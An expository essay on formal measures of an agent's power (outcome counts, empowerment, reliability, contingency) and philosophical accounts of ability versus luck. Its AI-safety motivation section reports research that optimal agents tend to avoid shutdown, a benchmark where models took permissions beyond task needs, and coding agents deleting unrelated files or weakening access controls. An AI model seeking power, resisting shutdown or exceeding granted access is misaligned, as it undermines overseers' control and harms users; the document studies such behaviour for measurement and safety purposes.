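# Possible outcomes and reliably controllable outcomes as measures of an agent's power

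## Outcomes, chance and the measurement of power

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions and so affects what happens next, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Its power is its ability to make things turn out one way rather than another. The simplest measure of power counts the different final results the agent could bring about. A prisoner in a locked cell can bring about far fewer than the same person outside with a car and some savings. The count works well when every action has a predictable effect. When chance plays a part, it also includes results that the agent could get only by luck, and researchers have proposed several other measures that give such results less weight or none.

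Options have some value even to a person with no present use for them. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would prefer to own one, even with no bottle to open, and could decide this without imagining their whole life with and without it. The same goes for being rich, healthy or free. On their account, all of these make a person better prepared, and the number of open options is a rough proxy for preparedness.

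### Why researchers want a measure

One reason to measure power is to recognise an AI system that is gaining it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many simple environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, draw the practical conclusion that nobody can spot an AI amassing power without some way to measure it.

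Current tests of AI models use cruder measures. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a Linux machine, gave them 2,800 tasks in all, and checked whether they took resources or permissions beyond the minimum each task required. After correction against human annotations, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%. This method requires someone to specify the minimum for each task. That is feasible for configuring a login service, though even there the automated judges at first flagged too much, and it is much harder for a long, open-ended assignment. A formal measure of power would not depend on specifying a minimum.

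A high power measurement would not prove bad intent, however. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent that only wants to benefit humanity may also seek power, if power means the ability to achieve a range of goals.

A second use is to discourage side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that carries a box across a room without breaking the vases, and one that removes a computer virus without deleting other files. Because listing every forbidden disruption is impractical, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions make states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The file example has since become an everyday problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) deals with coding agents that complete the user's task but delete unrelated files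 or weaken access controls along the way.

The third concern is how much power people keep. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can no longer find the route alone. The driver's goals have not changed, and no single piece of advice did any harm. To detect such a loss, Oberman requires "a measure of steering, not luck", one that tracks the ability to change outcomes rather than how good the available outcomes happen to be. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and propose that an AI system pursue a measure of human power as its objective.

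### States, actions and policies

Most of this work uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation; a set of actions; and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The textbook version also includes a reward for each step, but Turner and colleagues leave it out of the basic model because power concerns what an agent could do under many different goals.

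A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each situation. The following example shows how much this differs from a fixed list of actions. A robot stands in an icy yard, one square south of a doorway, and its goal is to be in the doorway after two steps. The action "north" moves it one square north with probability 0.8; otherwise its wheels spin and it stays put. The action "wait" always leaves it where it is.

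- The fixed list "north, wait" succeeds with probability 0.8.
- The fixed list "north, north" succeeds only if exactly one of the two moves works, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Two successful moves carry the robot through the doorway and out the other side.
- The policy "go north unless already in the doorway, in which case wait" fails only if the wheels spin twice, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

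No other policy does better, so the attainment probability of ending in the doorway is 0.96. The attainment probability of an outcome *o* is the highest probability of *o* that any policy open to the agent achieves, or the maximum of P(*o* | π) over those policies π. Which policies are open depends on the agent's means. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026), in *The resource elasticity of control*, contrast a cyclist, whose control over the commute grows with the power they can put into the pedals, with a bus passenger, who has the same choice of routes as anyone else who can pay the fare.

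Krakovna and colleagues use a measure closely related to attainment probability, namely the highest probability of *ever* reaching a given state under any policy. Reaching a state at some point differs from ending in it. A passenger on a train that stops at twelve stations, with no way to get off before the terminus, is certain to pass through twelve states but has no choice about any of them. Counting visited states would give this passenger a score of twelve, whereas counting final outcomes gives the sensible score of one.

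An outcome here means one of a set of mutually exclusive final results, such as the state of the world after a fixed number of steps. Under any single policy, the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, whereas the probabilities of visiting various states can add up to far more, as they do on the train. Turner and colleagues make a similar distinction. They show that optimal agents tend not to *stay* in any one particular state, but warn that this does not mean the agents avoid passing through it.

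When a problem has no natural final moment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assign each run to whichever target the agent enters first, which again makes the targets mutually exclusive. However, an agent that reaches the right target after passing through another is then counted as failing. Goals about the path, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, fit the scheme if each state includes a record of what has happened so far.

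### The outcome count

The outcome count is the number of outcomes that the agent has a probability above zero of attaining, however small. Turner and colleagues use the same test to define which states are reachable after an action, but they measure power by how well the agent could do on average across many possible reward functions.

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the count to base 2 and express it in bits. One possible outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. With the logarithm, independent choices add to the total instead of multiplying it. For example, suppose a robot that can break vases but cannot mend them is in a room with three vases, and the outcome is which vases are standing at the end of the day. While all three stand, the robot can bring about any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, or 3 bits. After it breaks one, 4 outcomes remain, or 2 bits. After it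 breaks all three, only 1 outcome remains, or 0 bits.

The vases also show why a count is useful for penalising side effects. An older approach penalises the agent only for losing the ability to restore the starting state. Breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking all three adds no further penalty, and the agent has no reason to spare the other two. The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues averages the loss of reachability over all states. Each state in this room is either certainly reachable or unreachable, so the penalty is the fraction of states lost, which is 4/8 for one broken vase and 7/8 for all three.

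The count of outcomes depends on how finely one describes them. If a robot leaves a different pattern of dust behind on every path, its count is enormous when the description includes the dust and modest when it includes only the robot's position. The count also covers what the agent could do, not just what it actually does. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, compare a hiker who stays on a mountain peak with one who picks a trail and walks down. Only the second is exerting control, but the first is also in control, since every trail is still open from the peak.

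### Why the count and channel capacity agree without chance

The best-known alternative to counting possible outcomes is empowerment, a measure from information theory. It treats the agent's actions as a message sent and the resulting state of the world as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information, in bits, that the actions can carry to later states. In a deterministic world, where each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

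Salge and colleagues derive this in a few lines. Write A for the action sequence and S for the outcome. The information that one carries about the other is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In a deterministic world nothing remains, so H(S | A) = 0 and the capacity is simply the largest value that H(S) can take. The entropy of *n* possible outcomes is at most log₂ *n*, and it reaches that value exactly when all *n* are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this. For each reachable outcome it picks one action sequence that leads there, ignores the remaining sequences, and chooses among its picks with probability 1/*n* each. The capacity is therefore log₂ *n*.

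Picking one sequence per outcome matters because several sequences often lead to the same place. In the maze that researchers first used to illustrate empowerment, the agent can step north, east, south or west, or do nothing, so there are 25 possible two-step sequences. Away from the walls, these lead to only 13 squares. Five of the sequences end where they began, while only one ends two squares to the north. An agent that chose evenly among all 25 sequences would transmit about 3.54 bits. If it chose evenly among 13 sequences, one for each square, it would transmit log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits, which is the capacity.

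A fixed list of actions is also as good as a policy here, because the agent can work out in advance every state it will meet. Unlike the robot on the ice, it gains nothing by looking before the second step.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) made practical use of this equality in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, which studied agents in a block world with too many action sequences to try them all. They tried a random sample and counted the different end states. Reaching a state once was enough, since the same sequence always leads to the same state in a deterministic world. In one test, random sampling hit one state 91% of the time and each of nine others 1% of the time. The estimate needed many more samples than it would have if the states were equally likely, but it still approached the logarithm of ten. An agent that knows the right sequence can fully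 control an outcome that random behaviour almost never produces.

Other measures also agree with the count when actions have certain outcomes. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can choose among *k* goals and attain any of them for sure has log₂ *k* bits of power. Turner and colleagues assign each state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state then expects 1/2 per step, one that can settle in the better of two expects 2/3, and one that can settle in the best of *n* expects *n*/(*n* + 1). All these measures rise with the count, so they rank situations in the same order. With four switches, each producing its own outcome with certainty (the four-switch case from here on), the log count, the capacity and Heitzig and Potham's measure all equal 2 bits. This agreement helps explain why people who worked mainly with deterministic examples treated counting reachable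 states and computing empowerment as the same exercise.

### Reliability and contingency

Because of chance, an outcome can be possible for an agent without being reliably controllable. Reliability and contingency help describe this difference. Reliability is how probable an outcome is when the agent tries for it. Contingency is how much the outcome's probability depends on what the agent does.

Pedestrian crossings are an example of both. Luo (2004), in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, reported that signs at thousands of New York intersections had for years told people to push a button and wait for the walk signal. The city had switched to computer-controlled signals and, according to 99% Invisible's *User Illusion*, had disconnected most of the buttons. WHYY's *Streetsplainer* explains that removing them would have cost too much in labour. Traffic engineers in Philadelphia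 told WHYY that the buttons there do work.

Suppose that at one crossing a working button brings the walk signal within two minutes, and the signal never comes unless someone presses it. At another crossing the button is dead, and a timer brings the signal within two minutes regardless. The signal's attainment probability is 1 at both crossings, and so is its reliability for a pedestrian who presses correctly. A visitor who presses the wrong button one time in five has a reliability of only 0.8 at the working crossing, but the attainment probability there is still 1 because a better policy is available. The two crossings differ in contingency, which psychologists compute as the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action. This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the working button and 1 − 1 = 0 for the dead one.

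Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, treat this second probability as essential to control, because a person does not control an outcome that is equally likely whatever they do. People's judgements of their own control follow the same pattern. In an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson, described in *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits*, pressing a button produced an outcome 85% of the time in every group. The groups differed only in how often the outcome came without a press, and their ratings of control varied accordingly.

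Counting possible outcomes is enough to measure an agent's power correctly at these two crossings. The possible outcomes are "signal within two minutes" and "no signal within two minutes". An agent with the working button can reach both, which gives 1 bit, while an agent with the dead button can reach only the first, which gives 0 bits. Counting is enough in any deterministic world. An agent there can either bring about an outcome with certainty or not at all, so reliability needs no separate check. Contingency needs no check either, because a second outcome is reachable only if different actions lead to different results.

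Suppose a sensor replaces the timer at the dead crossing. It responds to passing traffic and brings the signal within two minutes half the time, whatever the pedestrian does. Each of the two outcomes then has an attainment probability of 0.5. The outcome count rises to two and the log count to 1 bit, the same as for the working button, but the channel capacity stays at zero.

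## Why counting possible outcomes overstates control

The outcome count can go wrong, as it does at the crossing with the sensor, wherever chance plays a part. The case against the outcome count is a short argument:

1. An agent's power is what it can bring about.
2. An agent does not bring about an outcome that it could get only by luck.
3. The outcome count includes outcomes that the agent could get only by luck.
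4. So the outcome count overstates the agent's power.

Any error in counting possible outcomes overstates an agent's control. The count includes every outcome the agent can reliably produce, because each has an attainment probability above zero, but it can also include outcomes the agent cannot reliably produce.

### Four examples

Four small cases help in checking these steps, and they also give other measures something to compete on.

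| Case | What the agent's actions do | Outcome count | Log count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-switch | Four actions, each producing its own outcome with certainty | 4 | 2 bits |
| Lottery | Every action leads to the same uniform draw over 1,000 outcomes | 1,000 | 9.97 bits |
| Noisy selector | Four actions and four outcomes; the chosen outcome occurs 90% of the time, and otherwise one of the other three, equally likely | 4 | 2 bits |
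| Long-shot | Two actions with certain outcomes, and a gamble that yields a third outcome with probability *p* and otherwise the first | 3 | 1.58 bits |

The agent in the lottery case cannot change the chance of any outcome, yet it scores about 10 bits, five times as many as the agent with four working switches. The noisy selector scores the same as the four switches, and would still do so if the agent got its chosen outcome only 26% of the time, barely better than a random pick. In the long-shot case, the count is 3 whether *p* is one half or one in a billion, and drops to 2 only when *p* is exactly zero.

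### Testing the premises

Some political theorists and computer scientists hold that power is what an agent can bring about. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses two versions of this idea. Keith Dowding defines "outcome power" as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help to bring them about. Brian Barry defines power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the person wants. Turner and colleagues adopt what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Barry's definition applies most clearly to the lottery case, where the agent has no power because it changes nothing from what it would otherwise have been.

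The set of possible outcomes measures what might happen with an agent at the controls, including effects that nobody intends, which is closer to danger than to power. A toddler in the cab of a crane can cause a great many outcomes, and a site manager should consider all of them when deciding how far back to keep the public. But counting them all as power would rate the toddler as powerful as a trained crane operator.

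In the argument above, "luck" means chance, but Barry uses the word for the probability of getting what you want without trying. A pedestrian at the dead crossing with a timer is lucky in his sense, even though the walk signal is certain to come. Lukes and Haglund strongly object to explaining social advantages as luck, particularly to Dowding's view that capitalists are "systematically lucky". But even they accept that winning a lottery, the central case here, may indicate luck.

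Computer scientists make a similar distinction. In *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) observe that people often call a state "reachable" if some policy has a non-zero probability of eventually getting there. They prefer the term "controllable", for a state that some policy reaches consistently. In one of their examples, the agent's first step takes it at random to one of several intermediate states, from which it can go on to a particular final state. The agent controls the final state but none of the intermediate ones, even though they are closer, because no policy can choose which of them it lands in.

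Reaching an outcome can also depend on luck in a deterministic world, if the agent doesn't know which action leads to it. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. In their formal version, the number of available actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. One action leads to the first outcome, another to the second, and all the rest to the third. An agent that knows which actions lead to the first two outcomes can bring about any of the three, but an agent that has to guess will in practice always get the third.

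Counting possible outcomes still overstates control if a limited agent's power is calculated, as Turner and colleagues suggest, from the best policy it knows about instead of the best policy there is. Any agent can guess, and guessing gives the two rare outcomes a probability above zero, so the count is 3 for both agents. Similarly, a burglar who spins the dial of a safe at random has the same two possible outcomes, open and shut, as the owner who knows the combination.

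The premise about luck is harder to defend in the long-shot case, because an agent that takes the gamble raises the chance of the third outcome from zero to *p*. Barry calls such an increase "decisiveness", and Dowding's phrase about helping to bring outcomes about arguably covers it too. Heitzig and Potham make it an axiom that a person's capability to attain a goal is zero only if there is no chance of attaining it. There are therefore serious arguments for counting long shots as power, and anyone who flatly denies that they are needs to explain why.

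Even if an agent has some power over an outcome it can bring about only one time in a thousand, it has more power over one it can bring about every time. Counting possible outcomes adds 1 for each, so it overstates the agent's power over the unlikely outcome.

Heitzig and Potham build this weaker claim into their measure as a second axiom, which they call reliability preference. They argue that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than a person who can choose between two coin tosses. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the two tosses have four possible results between them, and a person who tries for any one of these results has a one-half probability of getting it. Counting outcomes gives 4 for the coin tosses and 2 for the certain outcomes,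 so it ranks the person with the coin tosses as more powerful.

The count includes lucky outcomes by definition, and at least one published measure of choice counts outcomes this way when chance is present. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) define an agent's "discrete choice" as the number of states that the agent, following its usual policy, has a positive probability of being in after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that this measure discards information about how probable each state is, and they offer other measures beside it.

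The objection does not apply to Krakovna and colleagues, whose measure already uses probabilities, or to Salge and colleagues, who count states only in deterministic worlds and use the full distribution of outcomes when there is noise. It does apply to some measures, but fewer than the frequent talk of "reachable states" might suggest.

### Noise enlarges the count

The lottery case may look contrived, but the same error appears in any system when somebody adds noise to it. Take any agent and introduce a fault. With probability ε, the fault discards the normal result and draws a replacement from some fixed distribution N. Otherwise everything works as before. A policy π that used to produce outcome *o* with probability P(*o* | π) now produces it with probability

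(1 − ε) · P(*o* | π) + ε · N(*o*).

As long as ε is below 1, every outcome that was possible remains possible, and every outcome the fault can produce also becomes possible, so the count stays the same or rises.

The term ε · N(*o*) is the same for any two policies, so noise reduces the difference between their probabilities of producing *o* to (1 − ε) times what it would be without noise. As ε increases, the agent's choice of policy has less effect on the probability of any outcome.

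Even when a fault can occur at each of many steps, it does not lower the count of possible outcomes, because there is always some chance that it never occurs. An obstacle that changes the outcome every time, such as a landslide that is certain to block the only road, can lower the count.

Suppose the fault in the four-switch case draws from 1,000 outcomes that no switch produces. Without the fault, the count of possible outcomes is 4. If the fault occurs once in a billion presses, the count rises to 1,004, and the log count rises from 2 bits to almost 10. The count stays at 1,004 when the fault rate is 50%, and even at 99%, when the agent gets the outcome it chose once in a hundred tries. At 100%, the switches have no effect and the agent is in the lottery case, with a count of 1,000.

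In other systems, the number of possible outcomes stays the same while control shrinks. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) uses a standard test problem in which a taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, and each attempt to drive has a 20% chance of producing a random movement instead. From a square with no walls around it, a single action can leave the taxi on any of the four neighbouring squares, or on its current square if the driver tries to pick up a passenger who is not there. That makes five possible outcomes, whether the chance of random movement is 0%, 20% or 100%. At 100%, however, the driver can choose only between staying put and moving in a random direction.

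When noise can lead to any outcome, counting possible outcomes gives every agent the same score, however much control it has. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) gives a simple example, a point that moves by Brownian motion, which is continuous and random. The model has no control input, yet after any length of time, however short, the point could be anywhere in the space. Giving an agent powerful control over the point's motion would not enlarge the set of possible positions, because the set already includes the whole space.

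Noise of this kind is common in practice. Jung and colleagues add a little bell-curve noise to their simulated control tasks to represent the limited precision of a robot's actions or sensors. They also need it because, in a noiseless simulation with continuous states, each action usually leads to a different state, so their measure would give every state the maximum value. With the same noise, however, an outcome count could not distinguish a pendulum with a motor from one without, because a bell curve has no outer limit and both pendulums would have exactly the same possible positions.

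### What an agent that maximised the count would do

An inflated score does more harm when an agent takes it as a goal. Suppose an agent tries to maximise its outcome count and can enter either a room with four working switches or a room with the lottery. It would choose the lottery, because the lottery has 1,000 possible outcomes and the switches have only 4. If it were in the room with the switches, it would have a reason to loosen the wiring, provided the faults could produce new outcomes.

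An agent cannot increase its number of possible outcomes by tossing a coin to decide which switch to press, because the count already includes what each switch does. The agent would need an outside source of randomness that could lead to outcomes its own actions cannot reach.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained agents to pursue a related goal on behalf of another agent, the leader. The helper does not know what the leader wants, so it tries to give the leader as much choice as possible. In one of their grid worlds, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open, so in that case giving the leader more choice does help it.

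Suppose a helper could either hold open the door to one more room or release the brake on the leader's cart at the top of a hill. Once released, the cart might roll to any of twenty places. A helper that maximised discrete choice would release the brake.

Franzmeyer and colleagues guard against one version of this problem. They calculate the leader's choice for given actions of the helper, so the helper cannot raise the score merely by moving at random, though randomness in the environment still raises it.

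Their entropy-based alternative, "entropic choice", accounts for each state's probability but has the same problem. They show that it equals the information that the leader's actions carry about the later state, plus the uncertainty about that state that remains once the actions are known. This remaining uncertainty is pure noise. In the lottery case, entropic choice is entirely noise and is as large as the log count. With either measure, a helper can gain as much by making the leader's world less predictable as by giving the leader more to choose from.

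### Counting actions instead

Counting the actions available to an agent, rather than the outcomes that might happen, can also overstate its control. Reversi players try to keep their mobility high, meaning the number of moves open to them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv cite mobility as one of the inspirations for empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, but they also explain why counting actions is not enough. They describe an agent that can perform a hundred different actions but has no control over the world, because all of them have the same result as far as the agent can perceive. A count of its actions would give it 6.6 bits. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has only 1 bit, but it can choose between two futures.

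Mobility is a useful measure in Reversi because different moves generally lead to different positions. In other settings, many actions may lead to the same outcome. In the maze, for example, the 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 squares. Giving an agent more buttons that ring the same bell would likewise raise its action count without adding any outcomes.

Actions that have the same consequences are better treated as one option. Klyubin and colleagues suggest grouping action sequences that lead to the same probability distribution over results. Turner and colleagues similarly count two policies as different options only if the policies lead the agent, on average, to spend its time differently across the states. By this standard, the agent with a hundred equivalent actions and the agent in the lottery case each have one option.

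Counting distinct probability distributions is a clear improvement on both simpler counts, but it treats a tiny difference in probability the same as a large one. Suppose a hundred actions each toss a coin, and the chance of heads rises in equal steps from 50.0% for the first action to 50.1% for the last. No two of these distributions are the same, so the agent has a hundred options. Turner and colleagues also discard any option that is never the single best choice under any goal, which here leaves only the two extremes. The agent then has as many options as a person with a working light switch, although it can shift the chance of heads by only a tenth of a percentage point. Their own measure of power does not have this flaw, because under any goal this agent could do only very slightly better than one with no choice.

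### Deleting tiny probabilities

A defender of the outcome count might answer that modellers can leave out such remote possibilities. If a fault strikes once in a billion presses, a modeller can round its probability down to zero, and the count for the four switches goes back to 4. Modellers constantly make simplifications like this, and any sensible model of a light switch leaves out the chance that a meteorite hits the house.

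Rounding small probabilities down to zero requires a cut-off. The outcome count was appealing because it did not need one, and its definition does not help the modeller choose one. A modeller who deletes small probabilities therefore adopts a cut-off without giving a reason for it.

Carelessly choosing which unlikely outcomes to delete from a model can make it badly wrong. An event with a one-in-a-million chance at each step has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million steps, so a modeller who deletes it from every step removes something that will probably happen. If each of a million outcomes has a one-in-a-million chance, deleting them all leaves the model with no possible outcomes.

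When noise has no upper limit, engineers use a cut-off and state it explicitly. Jafarpour and colleagues replace the set of all possible positions with a set that contains the system's position with probability at least 1 − δ, for example 99.9%, and they make δ part of the definition. Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026) likewise attach an explicit probability to each set they construct in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*.

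In problems like that of the randomly moving point, the exact probability level may not matter much. In one dimension, after one unit of time, a 99.9% set extends about 3.3 units on either side of the start, and a 99.9999% set about 4.9. In the lottery case, a small change in the level can change the count from 1,000 to zero. If the modeller deletes every outcome with a probability below 0.0009, all 1,000 remain, but none remain if the cutoff is 0.0011.

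Deleting improbable outcomes also doesn't help at the crossing with the sensor, because both outcomes there are far too probable for a modeller to treat as impossible.

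## Ability compared with luck

At the crossing with the sensor, the walk signal may well come within two minutes, but the pedestrian is not able to make it come. English uses "can" for both possibility and ability. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, points out that "you can fall off that cliff" has the same form as "I can dance" but does not describe an ability. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what an ability requires beyond possibility.

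### Kenny's darts player and pack of cards

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave two examples that philosophers still argue about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities. In the first, a hopeless darts player hits the bull's-eye once in his life. Hitting it was possible for him, because he did it, but he could not repeat the throw, so Kenny concludes that he lacks the ability to hit the bull's-eye.

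In the second example, someone has a pack of cards and cannot see the faces. They can draw a card that is red or black on request, because every card is one or the other. But they cannot draw a red card on request, and they cannot draw a black one on request either.

Not everyone accepts Kenny's verdict on the darts player. The philosopher Peter Geach thought it obvious that people can do whatever they actually do. In his 2003 article "Agents' Abilities", Alfred Mele accommodates both views by distinguishing two senses of "able". In the weaker sense, which Mele calls simple ability, doing something is enough to show that one was able to do it. The stronger sense is the ability to do it intentionally, which requires some control over the result. The darts player had the simple ability to hit the bull's-eye on the day he did so, but he was never able to hit it intentionally. Likewise, someone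 who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in the weaker sense.

The number of possible outcomes measures something close to an agent's simple abilities. For most purposes, the ability to produce an outcome reliably matters more. For example, a team captain who needs a bull's-eye to win the match gains almost nothing from a player who can hit one but not reliably.

### Why ability does not split over "or"

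Kenny's card example also reveals a logical difference between ability and possibility. If it is possible that A or B happens, then it is possible that A happens or it is possible that B happens. Logicians write ◇ for "it is possible that" and ∨ for "or", so the principle is

◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B).

If "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. This follows from the usual analysis of possibility, in which something is possible if it happens in at least one possible world, meaning one complete way things could go. Any world in which "A or B" is true is a world in which A is true or B is true. The principle fails for what a person is able to bring about. In the card example, the person can draw a red or black card, but cannot ensure that it is red, or that it is black.

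A philosopher who treats ability as a kind of possibility can answer the darts example by choosing a weaker logic, in which what actually happens need not count as possible in the relevant sense. The card example is harder to answer, because the principle about "or" holds even in the weakest standard logic of possibility. Kenny concluded that ability is not any kind of possibility.

Mark Brown replied in 1988 that possible worlds can still describe ability if the analysis uses sets of worlds instead of single ones. We can think of each set as everything that might happen if the agent took a particular option. The agent is able to bring about A if some option leads to A in every world in its set. A person who draws a card gets a red card in some worlds and a black card in others. The person is therefore able to draw a card that is either red or black, but is not able to draw a red one, because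 no option leads to red in every world in its set.

The same reasoning works with probabilities. The attainment probability of A, written V(A), is the highest probability that any policy gives A. For any policy, the probability of "A or B" is at most the probability of A plus the probability of B. So if V(A or B) is above zero, V(A) or V(B) must be too, which means that if "A or B" is possible, at least one of A and B is possible. The same is not true of ability if ability requires a probability of at least 0.9. For the cards, V(red or black) is 1, but V(red) and V(black) are both 0.5. In general, if V(A or B) is at least 0.9, the most we can conclude is that V(A) or V(B) is at least 0.45. With *n* alternatives, this bound falls to 0.9/*n*.

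Counting possible outcomes overstates an agent's control because it ignores the difference between ability and luck. In the lottery case, it wrongly treats 1,000 possible outcomes as 1,000 things the agent can do.

Jaster develops another of Kenny's examples, in which the gap between possible and controllable outcomes is even larger. A player who can reliably hit a dartboard always hits some square millimetre of it, but cannot hit any particular one at will. The scoring area of a standard board covers about 90,000 square millimetres. If each square millimetre counts as a separate outcome, the player has about 90,000 possible outcomes, or 16.5 bits, although hitting the board may be the only thing they can do reliably.

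### How often the agent succeeds when it tries

Brown's requirement of success in every world is too strict for most real abilities. Even expert darts players sometimes miss. In the noisy selector case, the agent usually gets the outcome it chooses, but no action guarantees any outcome, so under Brown's requirement the agent has no ability to select any of them.

On Jaster's account, a person has an ability if they succeed in a large enough share, rather than all, of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do something. The share is at most 50% for drawing a red card and close to 100% for drawing a red or black card. A larger share also means a greater degree of ability. Jaster compares a weather forecaster who forecasts 99% of weather patterns correctly with one whose faulty method gets 55% right. It is possible for both to forecast the weather correctly, but the first is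 plainly better at it.

The share of successful attempts covers possible attempts as well as past ones. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye on the first throw and then gives up darts has a perfect record, but that record is only weak evidence of how further attempts would go.

On Jaster's account, a burglar who spins a safe's dial at random also lacks the ability to open it, because the burglar's intention to open it does not lead to the right sequence of turns. If the safe has 64,000 equally likely combinations, a single attempt succeeds with probability 1/64,000. Reliability applies the same success rate to outcomes, measuring how often an agent brings about an outcome when it intends to.

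The person must also be able to form the intention. Jaster describes a cult member who is too brainwashed to form the intention to leave. They might walk out easily if they wanted to, but there are no relevant situations in which they want to, so Jaster denies that they can leave. A measure that takes the best of all policies would include leaving among this person's options unless the modeller removed the policies they could never adopt.

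Jaster lets the context decide how large the share has to be. A darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a hundred throws does not usually count as able to hit it, but might in a conversation about what the player could possibly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a doubt about accounts that rely on context in a similar way: the meaning of "able" may shift with the speakers' interests, but it seems odd for a person's actual abilities to shift with them. This is a practical difficulty for measuring power, because two assessors with different interests would count different numbers of abilities in the same agent.

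Any single percentage would also probably fail as a cut-off. A golfer who sinks half of her long putts surely has some ability to sink them, but a gambler who correctly calls half of his coin tosses has no ability to call them. A cut-off above 50% excludes both and one at or below 50% includes both, so something other than the success rate must distinguish them.

The choice of relevant situations matters just as much. Someone who is good at handstands but has just broken an arm can do a handstand in one sense and not in another. In Jaster's terms, this person has the general ability, which depends on lasting features such as muscles and balance, but lacks the specific ability, which also depends on present circumstances. Success rates for the two can differ a lot. Suppose an archer hits the target 90% of the time in ordinary weather and 20% of the time in a gale, and a gale blows on one day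 in ten. The archer's success rate is 83% over all days, but 20% today if a gale is blowing.

In a Markov decision process, the relevant situations are those that could follow from the present state, weighted by their probabilities, but the modeller chooses what to include in the state. If the state includes the order of the cards in Kenny's pack, and a policy may depend on anything in the state, then some policy is certain to draw a red card. If the order is instead treated as chance, the best policy succeeds half the time. The second model is right for a person who cannot see the faces of the cards.

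Jaster also notes that the relevant situations and the successes among them are usually both infinite in number, so dividing one count by the other gives no proportion. Jaster suggests measuring the size of regions of possibilities instead of counting their members, or using probabilities if that fails. Measures of power that start from a Markov decision process already have probabilities, although someone has to estimate them.

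### Whether it is better to be powerful or lucky

A high success rate does not show control when the outcome would have happened anyway. At a crossing where the button does not work and a timer controls the walk signal, a pedestrian who wants the signal gets it every time. Jaster's definition avoids this problem because it concerns actions, and the pedestrian does not make the signal come. Applying the success rate to outcomes requires a separate way to handle such cases.

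Kenny held that nobody has the ability to bring about what is bound to happen. In Jaster's version of Kenny's example, a president can destroy Moscow and can also refrain, but has no ability to bring it about that he or she either destroys Moscow or does not. That outcome has a probability of 1 under every policy, so it would get a perfect score for reliability.

Brian Barry examined the same problem in politics, in a 1980 article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Barry divides a person's success, the probability that they get the outcome they want, into the part they would have had without trying and the part that trying adds:

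success = luck + decisiveness.

A resident who shares the tastes of nearly everyone else in town can get the library hours and park benches they like without ever attending a meeting. They may well be better off than an influential neighbour who spends every evening on committees. But if the resident's tastes change, the town's decisions will stay the same and no longer suit them, while the neighbour could still influence decisions after a change of mind.

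Barry's equation has an exact version for voting, which the British geneticist Lionel Penrose published in 1946. Suppose an odd number of people vote yes or no, each by independently tossing a fair coin, and the majority wins. For any one voter, let *d* be the probability that the others split evenly, so that this voter decides the result.

- With probability *d*, the others split evenly and the voter gets their way for certain.
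- With probability 1 − *d*, the others have already settled the result. The voter's own coin toss is independent of theirs, so it matches the result half the time.

The probability that the voter gets their way is therefore

*d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × ½ = ½ + *d*/2.

| Number of voters | Chance of deciding the result | Chance of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.688 |
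| 101 | 0.080 | 0.540 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0008 | 0.5004 |

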